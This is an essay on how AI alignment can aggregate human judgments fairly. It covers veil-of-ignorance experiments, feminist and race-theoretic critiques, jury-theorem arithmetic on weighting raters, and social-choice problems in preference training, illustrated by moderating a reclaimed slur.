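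Gabriel also suggests what people behind the veil might choose. They would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might insist on opportunities for human control, partly because they would value their own freedom whoever they turned out to be. And they might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and the people who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. Applied globally, it would mean that no system counted as aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people, which a chatbot sold by subscription might well not do.

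The choice would also depend on the kind of AI. People might want different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that runs part of a health service. Gabriel counts this flexibility as an advantage, but it requires the parties to know quite a lot about a technology before they choose principles for it.

Gabriel discusses two other fair procedures: looking for values that people already share, such as human rights, and combining everyone's views by voting or a similar method. He thinks developers could combine all three.

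### The harvesting game

Experimenters can't make people forget their religion or sex, but they can keep them from knowing their position in a game. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies, and 2,101 passed the comprehension checks.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants expected a bonus for each tree in their own harvest. The researchers told each participant that they alone would choose the assistant's principle, and that nobody else would find out. One option was "Collect as many trees as possible", which in practice meant helping people with dense fields. The other was to collect trees for the players "most disadvantaged"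 at the start. The control group learned which field they had before choosing, and those behind the veil learned afterwards. The other three players were bots, although in all but one of the studies the researchers said they were human.

The odds ratios below compare people behind the veil with people who knew their position. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of people behind the veil did.

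| Study | Recruits | What was different | Choosing to help the worst-off: odds ratio (95% interval) | Keeping a choice that had become costly: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants steered a figure through a live game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
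| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The two large studies give a better estimate of the effect's size than the first study, whose interval is very wide. They suggest that the veil roughly doubles the odds of choosing to help the worst-off, or a little more.

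The last column comes from a test of Rawls's idea that people would stand by their choice after the veil had lifted. After the round, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The informative participants were those whose chosen principle had just helped them but would not help them in their new field. In the first three studies, people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to stick with their principle.

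This was true mainly of people who had chosen to help the worst-off. In the second study, 66% of those behind the veil kept that choice when it had come to put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice in the control group. Among people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, 29% kept their choice behind the veil and 33% did in the control group. So the veil did not make people more committed to their choices in general.

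Part of the difference between 66% and 30% probably comes from the design, because the test covers only people who had benefited from their own choice. Those in the control group had known they would benefit, and many must have chosen for that reason, so it isn't surprising that they switched when their interests changed. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The result is good evidence that hiding people's positions prevents selfish choices, but weaker evidence that thinking behind a veil makes anyone more committed to fairness.

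Weidinger and colleagues also asked whether people behind the veil were being fair or just cautious. Participants explained their choices, and coders who didn't know which group anyone was in marked the answers that mentioned fairness or equality. These answers were more common behind the veil in every study except the one with acknowledged bots, where the difference was not statistically significant. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a statistical measure of fit, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% and 1.0% for two measures of political orientation.

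The researchers conclude that fairness matters more than fear of ending up at the bottom. They may be right, but 51.2% probably overstates the difference. Participants explained their choices afterward, and people who have just chosen to help the "most disadvantaged" are likely to call this fair whatever their motive was. The veil also had an effect when participants knew the others were bots, toward whom fairness is a less likely motive. An experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, supports their view more clearly. In it, people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

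In the fifth study, participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but the principles had neutral names, and the veil no longer had a significant effect on their choices (p = 0.21). This study was small enough to miss a modest effect, although the study with acknowledged bots was about the same size and found one. Weidinger and colleagues take the result to mean that people need principles in words before they reason morally about them. If so, whoever writes the descriptions partly influences what an impartial person chooses.

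The game also let participants choose between only two principles. In earlier experiments on the distribution of wealth, Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for mixed rules that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the rest. In the apple game, such a rule might bring everyone up to six sacks before helping whoever can harvest most. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed rules for AI and including people from other countries, since they recruited only in the United Kingdom.

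### When veil reasoning favors the greater good

A separate group of experiments seems to support Harsanyi. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that after an exercise in veil reasoning, people made more utilitarian choices, meaning choices that did the most good in total.

One of their cases was the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push another person off a bridge into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would want purely for their own sake. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in six otherwise. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

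In another study, participants chose whether a real $200 donation went to a charity that cured blindness in the United States or to one in India that would cure more people. Karen Huang told the radio program Marketplace (2020) that the veil group imagined having a one-in-three chance of being an American who benefited and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian who did. They were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

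The researchers tested whether any exercise with probabilities makes people add up lives. They gave 735 people a dilemma in which a self-driving car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, and the comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups handled probabilities and imagined being other people, but only the veil exercise gave each person equal weight. Afterwards, the veil group was more favorable than the comparison group to a car that would swerve.

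*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports two later studies about a ventilator shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers asked 414 people and then another 1,276 whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Whichever patient was saved would live to 80. Someone with an equal chance of being each patient can expect 7.5 more years if the older patient gets the ventilator and 27.5 if the younger one does. Veil reasoning moved people toward saving the younger patient, especially older participants, who had tended to oppose this and now tended to accept it.

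The two research programs measured different things. Weidinger and colleagues mainly recorded what people chose while they didn't know their position, with money apparently at stake. Huang and colleagues mostly recorded the moral judgments people made after a veil-of-ignorance exercise, about a case where everyone's position was clear. During the exercise, Huang and colleagues also told people the odds and asked them to think selfishly.

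But the dilemmas described here explain most of the apparent conflict, because in them protecting the worst-off and doing the most good lead to the same choice. Someone dies whether or not anyone pushes the person off the footbridge, so the worst position is equally bad either way. Rawls's more exact rule, as Harsanyi reports it, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst position, then the third-worst, and so on. The second-worst-off person lives only if someone pushes, so the rule favors pushing. The same reasoning favors swerving to save nine pedestrians and curing more people of blindness. In the ventilator case, dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65, so maximin also favors the younger patient.

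These experiments therefore can't show that people behind a veil prefer Harsanyi's rule to Rawls's. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman treat their findings as support for consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend on outcomes. The findings count against some rules, such as serving whoever came first, but a follower of Rawls could accept every finding. The harvesting game does distinguish Rawls's theory from Harsanyi's, and most people behind the veil in that game chose to help the worst-off.

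### Somebody has to describe the positions

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what it was like to be in each position. That was easy because the positions differed in one obvious way, such as the number of trees or years of life. People choosing a rule about reclaimed slurs would have a harder time knowing what each position is like.

Suppose a platform's policy team wants to decide behind a veil whether to delete greetings like the one in our example. It lists four people the chooser might turn out to be and estimates how badly each rule would affect them, with 0 meaning no harm. It then speaks to gay users and learns that people who use the word often lose their accounts for using it, and so lose touch with most of their gay friends online, while gay people who hate the word mostly mute those who use it. The team revises its estimates. The numbers are invented.

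| | Sender | Friend | Gay stranger who hates the word | Straight bystander | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate: delete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First estimate: keep | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Revised estimate: delete | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.75 |
| Revised estimate: keep | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's both favor deleting the greeting on the first estimate and keeping it on the revised one. The veil kept the chooser impartial both times, but it did not correct the first row of the table.

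Several of Rawls's critics have made versions of this point. In an essay from the 1980s, the philosopher Seyla Benhabib distinguished the "generalized other", a person seen only as having the same rights as everyone else, from the "concrete other", a person with a particular history, needs and attachments. She argued that only generalized others remain behind Rawls's veil. The parties can't take other people's points of view because they don't know of any that differ from their own. Benhabib wanted actual conversations in which people explain their own needs.

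The political theorist Iris Marion Young was more suspicious of impartiality itself. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that people can only reason from a particular position, and that people in authority who claim to be impartial tend to present their own outlook as everyone's. In a later essay, she questioned whether people can imagine one another's lives at all. In her example, Oregon based a plan for rationing health care partly on surveys about life with various conditions. Many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead than use a wheelchair, but most wheelchair users don't feel that way about their own lives.

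This is a problem for Harsanyi in particular. His chooser has to imagine being in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes, so someone choosing a dormitory's meals has to consider how much the students like fish. Harsanyi admits that such comparisons are "often subject to considerable error", but thinks we make them every day and often agree about them. In the Oregon case, though, the able-bodied respondents who agreed with one another were making the same mistake. Adding more impartial choosers who shared that mistake would not remove it, just as adding raters would not remove the assumption they all shared in the earlier algebra.

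Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, objected in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005) to starting from an imagined just society. Rawls mainly asks which principles would govern a society whose members comply with them. Mills thought this left oppression out of the theory and gave little guidance on how to remedy it. The thick veil makes the problem worse because the parties don't know their society's history, including whether it practiced slavery. They also couldn't discuss our greeting, because they wouldn't recognize a reclaimed slur without knowing its history as an insult.

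Mills still saw a use for the veil. In later work he proposed telling the parties that they would enter a society shaped by racial domination and asking what they would want done about it. Anyone who might turn out to be Black there would have a self-interested reason to care about reparations.

Hiding information from an algorithm can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes a program that identified patients for extra care without using their race. It used past spending on their care to estimate how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower risk scores. The paper also reports that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk of reoffending. But blinding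 sometimes works. For example, more women won places in orchestras when musicians auditioned behind a screen.

These cases count against blind rules, but not directly against choosing rules behind a veil. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a man or a woman might well prefer a risk tool that took sex into account. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the gay user or the bystander might want the filter to consider who was speaking. But to choose well, they would have to know that sex or the speaker's identity made a difference.

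### Okin's reply

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin agreed with much of the feminist criticism of Rawls but wanted to keep the veil. In the first edition of his book, Rawls suggested thinking of the parties as "heads of families", so that they would look after their children's interests. Harsanyi repeated the phrase and added a joke about "Women's Lib". In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin argued that if the parties are heads of families, none of them has a reason to ask whether work and power are fairly divided at home. A party then can't turn out to be the wife who does the cooking and cleaning, work that Dorothy Smith thought men had mistaken for a natural activity.

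Okin's remedy was to apply the veil properly, so that the parties don't know their sex and have to consider that they might be that wife. She described a cartoon in which three elderly male judges look down and find they are pregnant, and one of them suggests reconsidering a decision. The judges already had legal principles, but they had never had to consider that the decision might apply to them.

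This led Okin to argue that the chooser behind the veil has to think as everybody in turn, including each of Benhabib's concrete others, and not as nobody in particular, as critics had pictured. To do that, real people need empathy and have to listen carefully to people whose lives are very different from theirs. They can't do it by introspection. On this reading, someone who chooses a rule for reclaimed slurs without learning what happens to the people who use them has not used the veil correctly.

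Okin successfully answers the claim that impartial choice must ignore differences between people, but she also concedes a great deal, because most of the difficult work now takes place before anyone chooses. The instruction to think as everybody doesn't specify who "everybody" includes, as Rawls's own omission shows, and it doesn't help a chooser notice when a sincere attempt at empathy has gone wrong, as it did in the Oregon survey.

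### Using the two methods in sequence

Harding's method is designed for that earlier work, but helps less when the answers conflict. If deleting the greeting hurts the two friends and keeping it hurts a gay stranger, starting from marginalized lives doesn't settle which harm should count for more, since all three are gay. Rawls and Harsanyi each offer a rule for deciding between such harms.

A platform could therefore use both. Its researchers would begin by finding out how each rule affects gay users who have had messages deleted and gay users who hate the word. People in each position would check the description of their own situation. A panel would then use an exercise like Huang and colleagues' to choose a rule as if its members didn't know which of these people they would be. A language model might also do this, if one could be impartial enough. Finally, the platform would show people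 in every position the rule and records of the rule's effects, and correct any descriptions that turned out to be wrong.

Rawls's strict veil would not allow this, because it hides the history and circumstances on which the descriptions depend. But Rawls intended the strict veil only for the most basic principles. He described later stages at which people design a constitution and then pass laws, learning more about their society at each stage while still ignoring their personal interests. A rule about slurs on a platform belongs at a later stage. Some of Gabriel's more general principles, such as requiring AI to be safe, could be chosen at the first stage.

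People who describe a position may disagree about it. Chance and colleagues found enough disagreement that "gay user" is too broad to count as one position. The researchers could divide it into people who enjoy the word, people who hate it and people who don't care. Harsanyi's chooser would then need to know how many people were in each group, while a chooser using maximin would need to know only which group was worst off.

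Maximin also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Because the rule protects whoever is worst off, each group does better by describing its own position as the worst, and a group that describes its troubles modestly may lose out. The platform can partly check these claims by counting how many accounts it has closed and seeing whether people who mute the word keep using the service, but it can't measure humiliation this way.

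Some disagreements have to be settled before the veil can help. Suppose a bystander says that seeing the word is a harm, even when friends use it with each other. Someone has to decide whether to list that as a harm in the table, and how large a number to give it, before an impartial chooser can compare anything. Gay users may know better than others what the word does to the people who use it, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide what counts as harm to a bystander. If the platform's staff decide instead, the panel's impartiality won't correct their mistakes.

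## The case for counting every judgment equally

If every judgment counts equally, nobody has to describe the positions or list the harms first. It is also cheap, which partly explains why developers do it so often, but there are more serious arguments for it.

### The jury theorem

The best-known argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions about the voters:

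- Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is more than one half.
- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other voter is.

The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For n voters it is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

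where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The raters make their mistakes on different messages, so the others usually outvote whoever is mistaken. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

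The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is such an answer to whether the friend felt demeaned by the greeting. It is less clear that there is one to how much a bystander's discomfort should weigh, although according to the encyclopedia, a society's existing norms could supply it.

Counting every judgment equally also means the developer doesn't have to certify anyone as an expert. The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People left out of a decision could therefore fairly object to being ruled by the supposed experts.

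Another argument is that each person should count once. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always responds to a change of vote in the direction of the change. Treating the options alike isn't always desirable, though. A platform that considers it worse to delete a message wrongly than to keep one wrongly might reasonably require seven votes out of ten to delete.

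The arguments about fairness apply to the people a decision affects. A company recruited the ten raters who judged the greeting, possibly with a screening test, so giving each rater one vote doesn't give each of the platform's users one vote. The argument from accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whom the raters represent.

### When one rater knows more

Suppose that five raters judge a message independently, and that one of them is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%. The majority is right if the first rater is right along with at least two of the others, or if the first rater is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

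0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 ≈ 0.786

So majority vote is right about 78.6% of the time, and the developer would do better to ignore four of the five raters.

The best rule gives each vote a weight that depends on the rater's accuracy. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, each independent vote multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for the first rater and 1.5 for each of the others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weight is

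w = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule. The first rater's weight is 2.20, and the other four have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The first rater therefore always decides, and the group is right 90% of the time. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate when errors are independent. They also show that majority vote is the best rule when all the voters are equally accurate.

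But the developer may be wrong about the first rater. If that rater is right only 60% of the time, deferring to them is right 60% of the time, while a majority vote of the five would be right about 68.3% of the time. An intermediate rule gives the first rater three votes, so that they are outvoted only when all four others disagree with them.

| Rule | First rater is right 90% of the time | First rater is right 60% of the time |
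|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 78.6% | 68.3% |
| Three votes for the first rater | 89.0% | 63.6% |
| First rater decides | 90.0% | 60.0% |

If these are the only two possibilities, one vote each is the best of the three rules when the developer is less than about 31% sure that the rater is the better kind. Letting the rater decide is best only above about 78%. In between, giving the rater three votes is best. Someone who suspects that a rater knows more, but can't prove it, therefore has good reason to give that rater extra weight, but usually not the whole decision.

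The same arithmetic applies to the greeting, because two raters against eight is the same ratio as one against four. If the eight are each right 60% of the time and the two gay raters 90%, the two outweigh the eight, and there is about a 76% chance the message is harmless. The label flips when the two raters' accuracy passes 83.5%, and a developer would need very good evidence to tell whether that accuracy is 80% or 87%.

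That evidence is hard to get when the correct label is in dispute. The usual statistical approach, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, estimates the labels and the raters' accuracy together. In a simple version, the program starts from the majority labels, scores each rater against them, reweights the votes, and repeats. *Beyond Consensus* notes that such methods assume a single hidden answer for each item and treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable raters.

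Suppose that 20 of 100 messages contain reclaimed slurs, and that the gay raters label all 100 correctly while the other raters, who are the majority, mislabel those 20. The gay raters' true accuracy is 100% and the others' is 80%, but when scored against the majority labels, the gay raters get 80% and the others get 100%. Weighting raters by these scores then gives the gay raters less influence, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

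A human supervisor may do no better. In *Towards Group Learning*, a judge who is right with probability q, and who assesses an expert by comparing answers, will on average estimate the expert's accuracy as

q × p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A judge who is right 60% of the time would estimate the accuracy of a 90% rater at 58% and that of a 60% rater at 52%. Both estimates are too low, but their order is right. If the judge is right about reclaimed slurs only 40% of the time, the estimates become 42% and 48%, so the better rater looks worse. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that even noisy weights can rescue a group with many incompetent voters, but the weights must generally rise with competence, and here they may fall.

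Ai and colleagues discuss "surprisingly popular" voting, which doesn't require known answers. People also predict how others will vote, and the winner is the answer that exceeds its predicted share by the most. If the raters expected 5% of the panel to call the greeting harmless and 20% did, "harmless" would win. This has worked on factual questions where most people are wrong and a better-informed minority knows the majority is wrong. But two trolls who called a vicious insult harmless could make their answer win in the same way, if nobody expected those votes. Ai and colleagues also found that the method did worse than majority vote in their model of combining answers from several language models, so they designed a different method.

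Sometimes outside evidence is available. The platform could ask senders and recipients what a sample of messages meant, then see which raters had guessed correctly. That would test raters on the factual question without assuming the majority is right.

### When the majority makes the same mistake

Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never meet. According to the encyclopedia, secret voting does not make votes statistically independent, because voters may share evidence, concepts or distractions. The context missing from the greeting is one such shared cause. Another is insecure pay, which Munir and colleagues say often leads workers to give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing money.

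In the five-rater example, suppose that the four weaker raters share every assumption and always vote together. Their four votes then carry the information of one, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, down from 78.6%. The first rater's judgment should therefore override theirs whenever that rater is more than 60% accurate. Deferring to the first rater is also no longer risky, because even at 60% accuracy that rater would do as well as the majority. How much weight a dissenter deserves depends partly on how many separate opinions the other raters hold.

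*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models acting as judges. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On this formula, a panel with the same correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 judges, however large it grew. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), even a unanimous verdict from ten models was worth only about 3.5 independent votes. The numbers for people will differ, but the formula applies to them too.

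Later versions of the jury theorem allow for judgments with shared causes, and they find that the majority's accuracy can level off below 100%. Suppose a labeling task gives raters enough information on 85% of messages and misleads most of them on the other 15%. As the number of raters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 85%. If reclaimed slurs are mostly in the 15%, a filter could score well overall and still fail the same people nearly every time.

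### Perspectival homogenization

Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the exclusion or weakening of relevant disagreement in some part of a system's design, evaluation or alignment. Majority vote excludes the gay raters' view of the greeting, and averaging dilutes it. Recruitment can have the same effect before anyone votes, and so can publishing only the combined labels afterwards.

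They describe this as a risk in the procedure as well as in the finished product. The team that collects labels is often separate from the team that deploys the filter. It may never learn whom the filter fails, but it can still check whether its own methods discard disagreement.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters on factual questions as well as on questions of taste or value, because it isn't always error. Clinicians disagree about how to label medical data, for example, partly because their expertise differs. In another of their examples, only one evaluator knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with an AI system's output, so only she notices that the output threatens someone's privacy. A majority vote would discard her answer, the most useful one, and a routine quality check might flag her as an outlier.

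This seems right, and red-teaming is an especially clear example. If one tester gets a system to reveal private information and four others fail, the vulnerability still exists, and no sensible team would put it to a vote. The privacy example also shows why reasons matter. The evaluator can show her colleagues the datasets, and they might then all reach the same conclusion with one vote each.

Disagreement among raters is also evidence about how confident to be in a label. A developer who learns that two raters in ten dissented should be less sure of the label, even if the developer still thinks the eight are right. Someone who sees only the majority label, such as "toxic", doesn't know that anyone disagreed.

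Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think that every dissent deserves protection, and their definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". Since they don't equate a standpoint with group membership, they suggest working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups rather than just hiring more gay raters. Such groups may well have thought harder about the issue than a random sample of gay users, but they also have their own politics. A developer who follows this advice must choose among them, and so again has to decide who is qualified to judge.

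### Standpoints conflict too

Defenders of equal counting can also object that standpoint theory needs a rule for combining judgments but doesn't supply one. Members of a group disagree, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs. *Beyond Consensus* warns against the "ecological fallacy" of inferring what a person thinks from what is typical of their group. If gay users split evenly over the greeting, tripling the weight of their judgments still leaves them evenly split.

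People also belong to several groups. Suppose a gay user's joke contains an insulting word for disabled people. The platform might give gay raters one collective vote and disabled raters another, but a rater who is both would then count twice. It could instead create a third group for raters who are both, but if the panel had only one such rater, that person would have as much say as all the other gay raters together. As the platform also divides raters by race, age and religion, the groups shrink toward individuals.

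Harding's advice to start from many lives, including conflicting ones, is sensible for research, where each life can suggest a new question. But the filter has to make a single decision, to keep the joke or delete it. Liam Kofi Bright's account of a standpoint does use a majority vote within the group, so it still counts judgments equally among the group's members.

A standpoint theorist can reply that the theory was never meant as a voting rule. When two witnesses to an accident disagree, investigators ask what each could see and look for further evidence. They don't conclude that witnesses are useless or that passers-by who saw nothing should have an equal say. This reply is good when there is a fact to find, but it helps less when two gay users agree about everything the word does and disagree about whether the platform should allow it.

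### How preference training counts the votes

Equal counting has a similar gap once there are more than two options. Suppose that three equally large groups of users rank what to do with the greeting:

- Keep it, then add a warning, then delete it.
- Add a warning, then delete it, then keep it.
- Delete it, then keep it, then add a warning (because a warning only draws attention to the word).

Two-thirds of users prefer keeping the greeting to adding a warning, two-thirds prefer adding a warning to deleting the greeting, and two-thirds prefer deleting it to keeping it. Each user's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved the most famous result of this kind in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. He showed that if people may rank three or more options in any order, no rule can always produce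 a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. The result must depend on how much people's preferences vary, since a million people who all agree produce no cycle.

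Combining answers can also go wrong when one label depends on several questions. Suppose a policy deletes a message only if it contains a slur, is aimed at a person, and would hurt that person. Each of three raters thinks a different one of these conditions fails. Every condition gets two votes out of three, so a platform that counts votes on each condition deletes the message, although all three raters would keep it. According to the encyclopedia, whether voting on the conditions or on the conclusion is more accurate depends roughly on which of the two people judge better. A platform could also ask different people about different conditions, for example asking gay users whether the word was affectionate.

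Preference training uses a particular voting rule, although most developers probably never chose it as one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data omit something that affects the raters' choices, such as who the raters are, the standard method ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other outputs.

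Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b, and r the score that the reward model learns. With unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the best fit satisfies, for every output a,

average over b of 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) = average over b of p(a, b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count, and the left-hand side rises with r(a). An output with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

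*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how counting every judgment equally can override a majority's first choice. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. Three prefer blue to red and red to green. If each person's preference in each pair counts as one win, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best.

Green affects this result even though nobody puts it first. If only red and blue were available, blue would win three to two. In preference training, developers or their models generate the options, so they can change which one wins by changing the others. Halpern and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which adding near-copies of one answer changes the scores of the others.

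The three people who like blue can also win by lying. If they claim to prefer green to red, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have this incentive in practice.

Many developers take the majority answer for each pair before training, a seemingly clerical step that can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue now comes first because it wins both of its contests, even though the five people and their preferences are the same.

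Neither rule is clearly fairer. The Borda count favors broadly acceptable outputs, which can protect a minority from an output that a narrow majority loves and the minority hates. But it can also favor bland answers over ones that matter a great deal to a few people.

Counting people's choices equally doesn't count their interests equally, because comparisons leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students, most of them from high-income families, apply to college. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grants then adds 3.2 units per student on average, but students would vote against it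 four to one. Harsanyi's chooser, who also gives everyone equal weight, would have the chatbot mention them.

More comparisons of the same kind won't fix this. Raters split evenly both when everyone is indifferent between two answers and when half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons reveals enough to tell these cases apart. But Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

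Real reward models can fail even more basic tests. They have to score outputs they have never seen, so they can't set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this constraint can lead a model to give one answer a lower score than another even when every rater prefers the lower-scored answer.

One response to cycles is to choose at random. A "maximal lottery" assigns probabilities to the options so that, on average, no alternative beats the lottery in a majority comparison. For the greeting, it would choose keep, label or delete with equal probability. This is impartial and might suit a chatbot that can vary its answers, but it would be a strange way to moderate messages, since the two friends could not know what would happen to their next message.

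### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers have developed several ways to avoid reducing raters' answers to one label. *Beyond Consensus*, which reviews more than 110 works, describes a gradual move from predicting the consensus toward predicting individuals, groups and whole distributions of answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a competition that covered the two main types of task, in which research teams predicted how raters would divide on an item and what label each rater would give.

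The predicted division, called a soft label, would be 80% toxic and 20% harmless for the greeting, so the program's output shows that the message is disputed. But the filter still needs a threshold for deleting messages. A 50% threshold would remove the greeting, as majority vote would, while a 90% threshold would keep it. A soft label also doesn't show why the two raters dissented.

Modeling each rater separately keeps more information. A program can learn that one rater usually accepts reclaimed slurs and another never does. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that language models could predict individual raters' labels effectively from examples, and that combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels. But the predictions include the raters' inconsistencies. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study in which people contradicted their own earlier answers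 about 25% of the time. The platform also still has to decide whose predicted answer to apply to a message between two people who were never raters.

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022, which makes that choice explicit. The program predicts how different people would vote, and the developer chooses the makeup of the jury. If everyone votes as on the invented panel, a jury of ten with two gay members calls the greeting toxic, while a jury of ten with six calls it harmless. This is more transparent than hiding the choice in a recruitment contract, but the developer still has to justify choosing six gay members. When there is little data about a group, the predicted votes may also reflect stereotypes about it.

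Siththaranjan and colleagues propose preserving disagreement in the reward model by learning a range of scores for each output. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for about 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each output near the bottom of its range reduced that to about 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from about 68% to 66%. This caution is useful when people disagree about dangerous instructions, but applied to everything, it could make a chatbot avoid any disputed subject, including reclaimed words.

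Fazelpour and Fleisher prefer to let raters exchange reasons before they vote. A gay rater could explain how friends use the word, and the others could question the explanation. For very large tasks, they suggest collecting written justifications, or showing people dissenting views only where they would help most.

Discussion could improve majority vote considerably. In the example with one 90% rater and four 60% raters, suppose that discussion raises the four to 75% and the raters' remaining errors are independent. Majority vote is then right about 93% of the time, which is better than the best rater alone. But people who talk to each other may also start making the same mistakes. Two gay raters in a room with eight confident strangers, for example, might give in. According to the encyclopedia, deliberation usually improves judgment, though it can spread misleading evidence or lead a group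 to follow a bad opinion leader.

Even after a good discussion, the ten could agree on the facts and still disagree about how much a bystander's discomfort matters. The platform would then need a rule for counting their judgments.

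## Whether marginalized people know more, and who holds a standpoint

The two gay raters in the example should outweigh the other eight if they are accurate enough, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect that they are. Standpoint theorists have offered several reasons, and their critics accept most of them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether outsiders can come to know as much and how to tell who has a standpoint.

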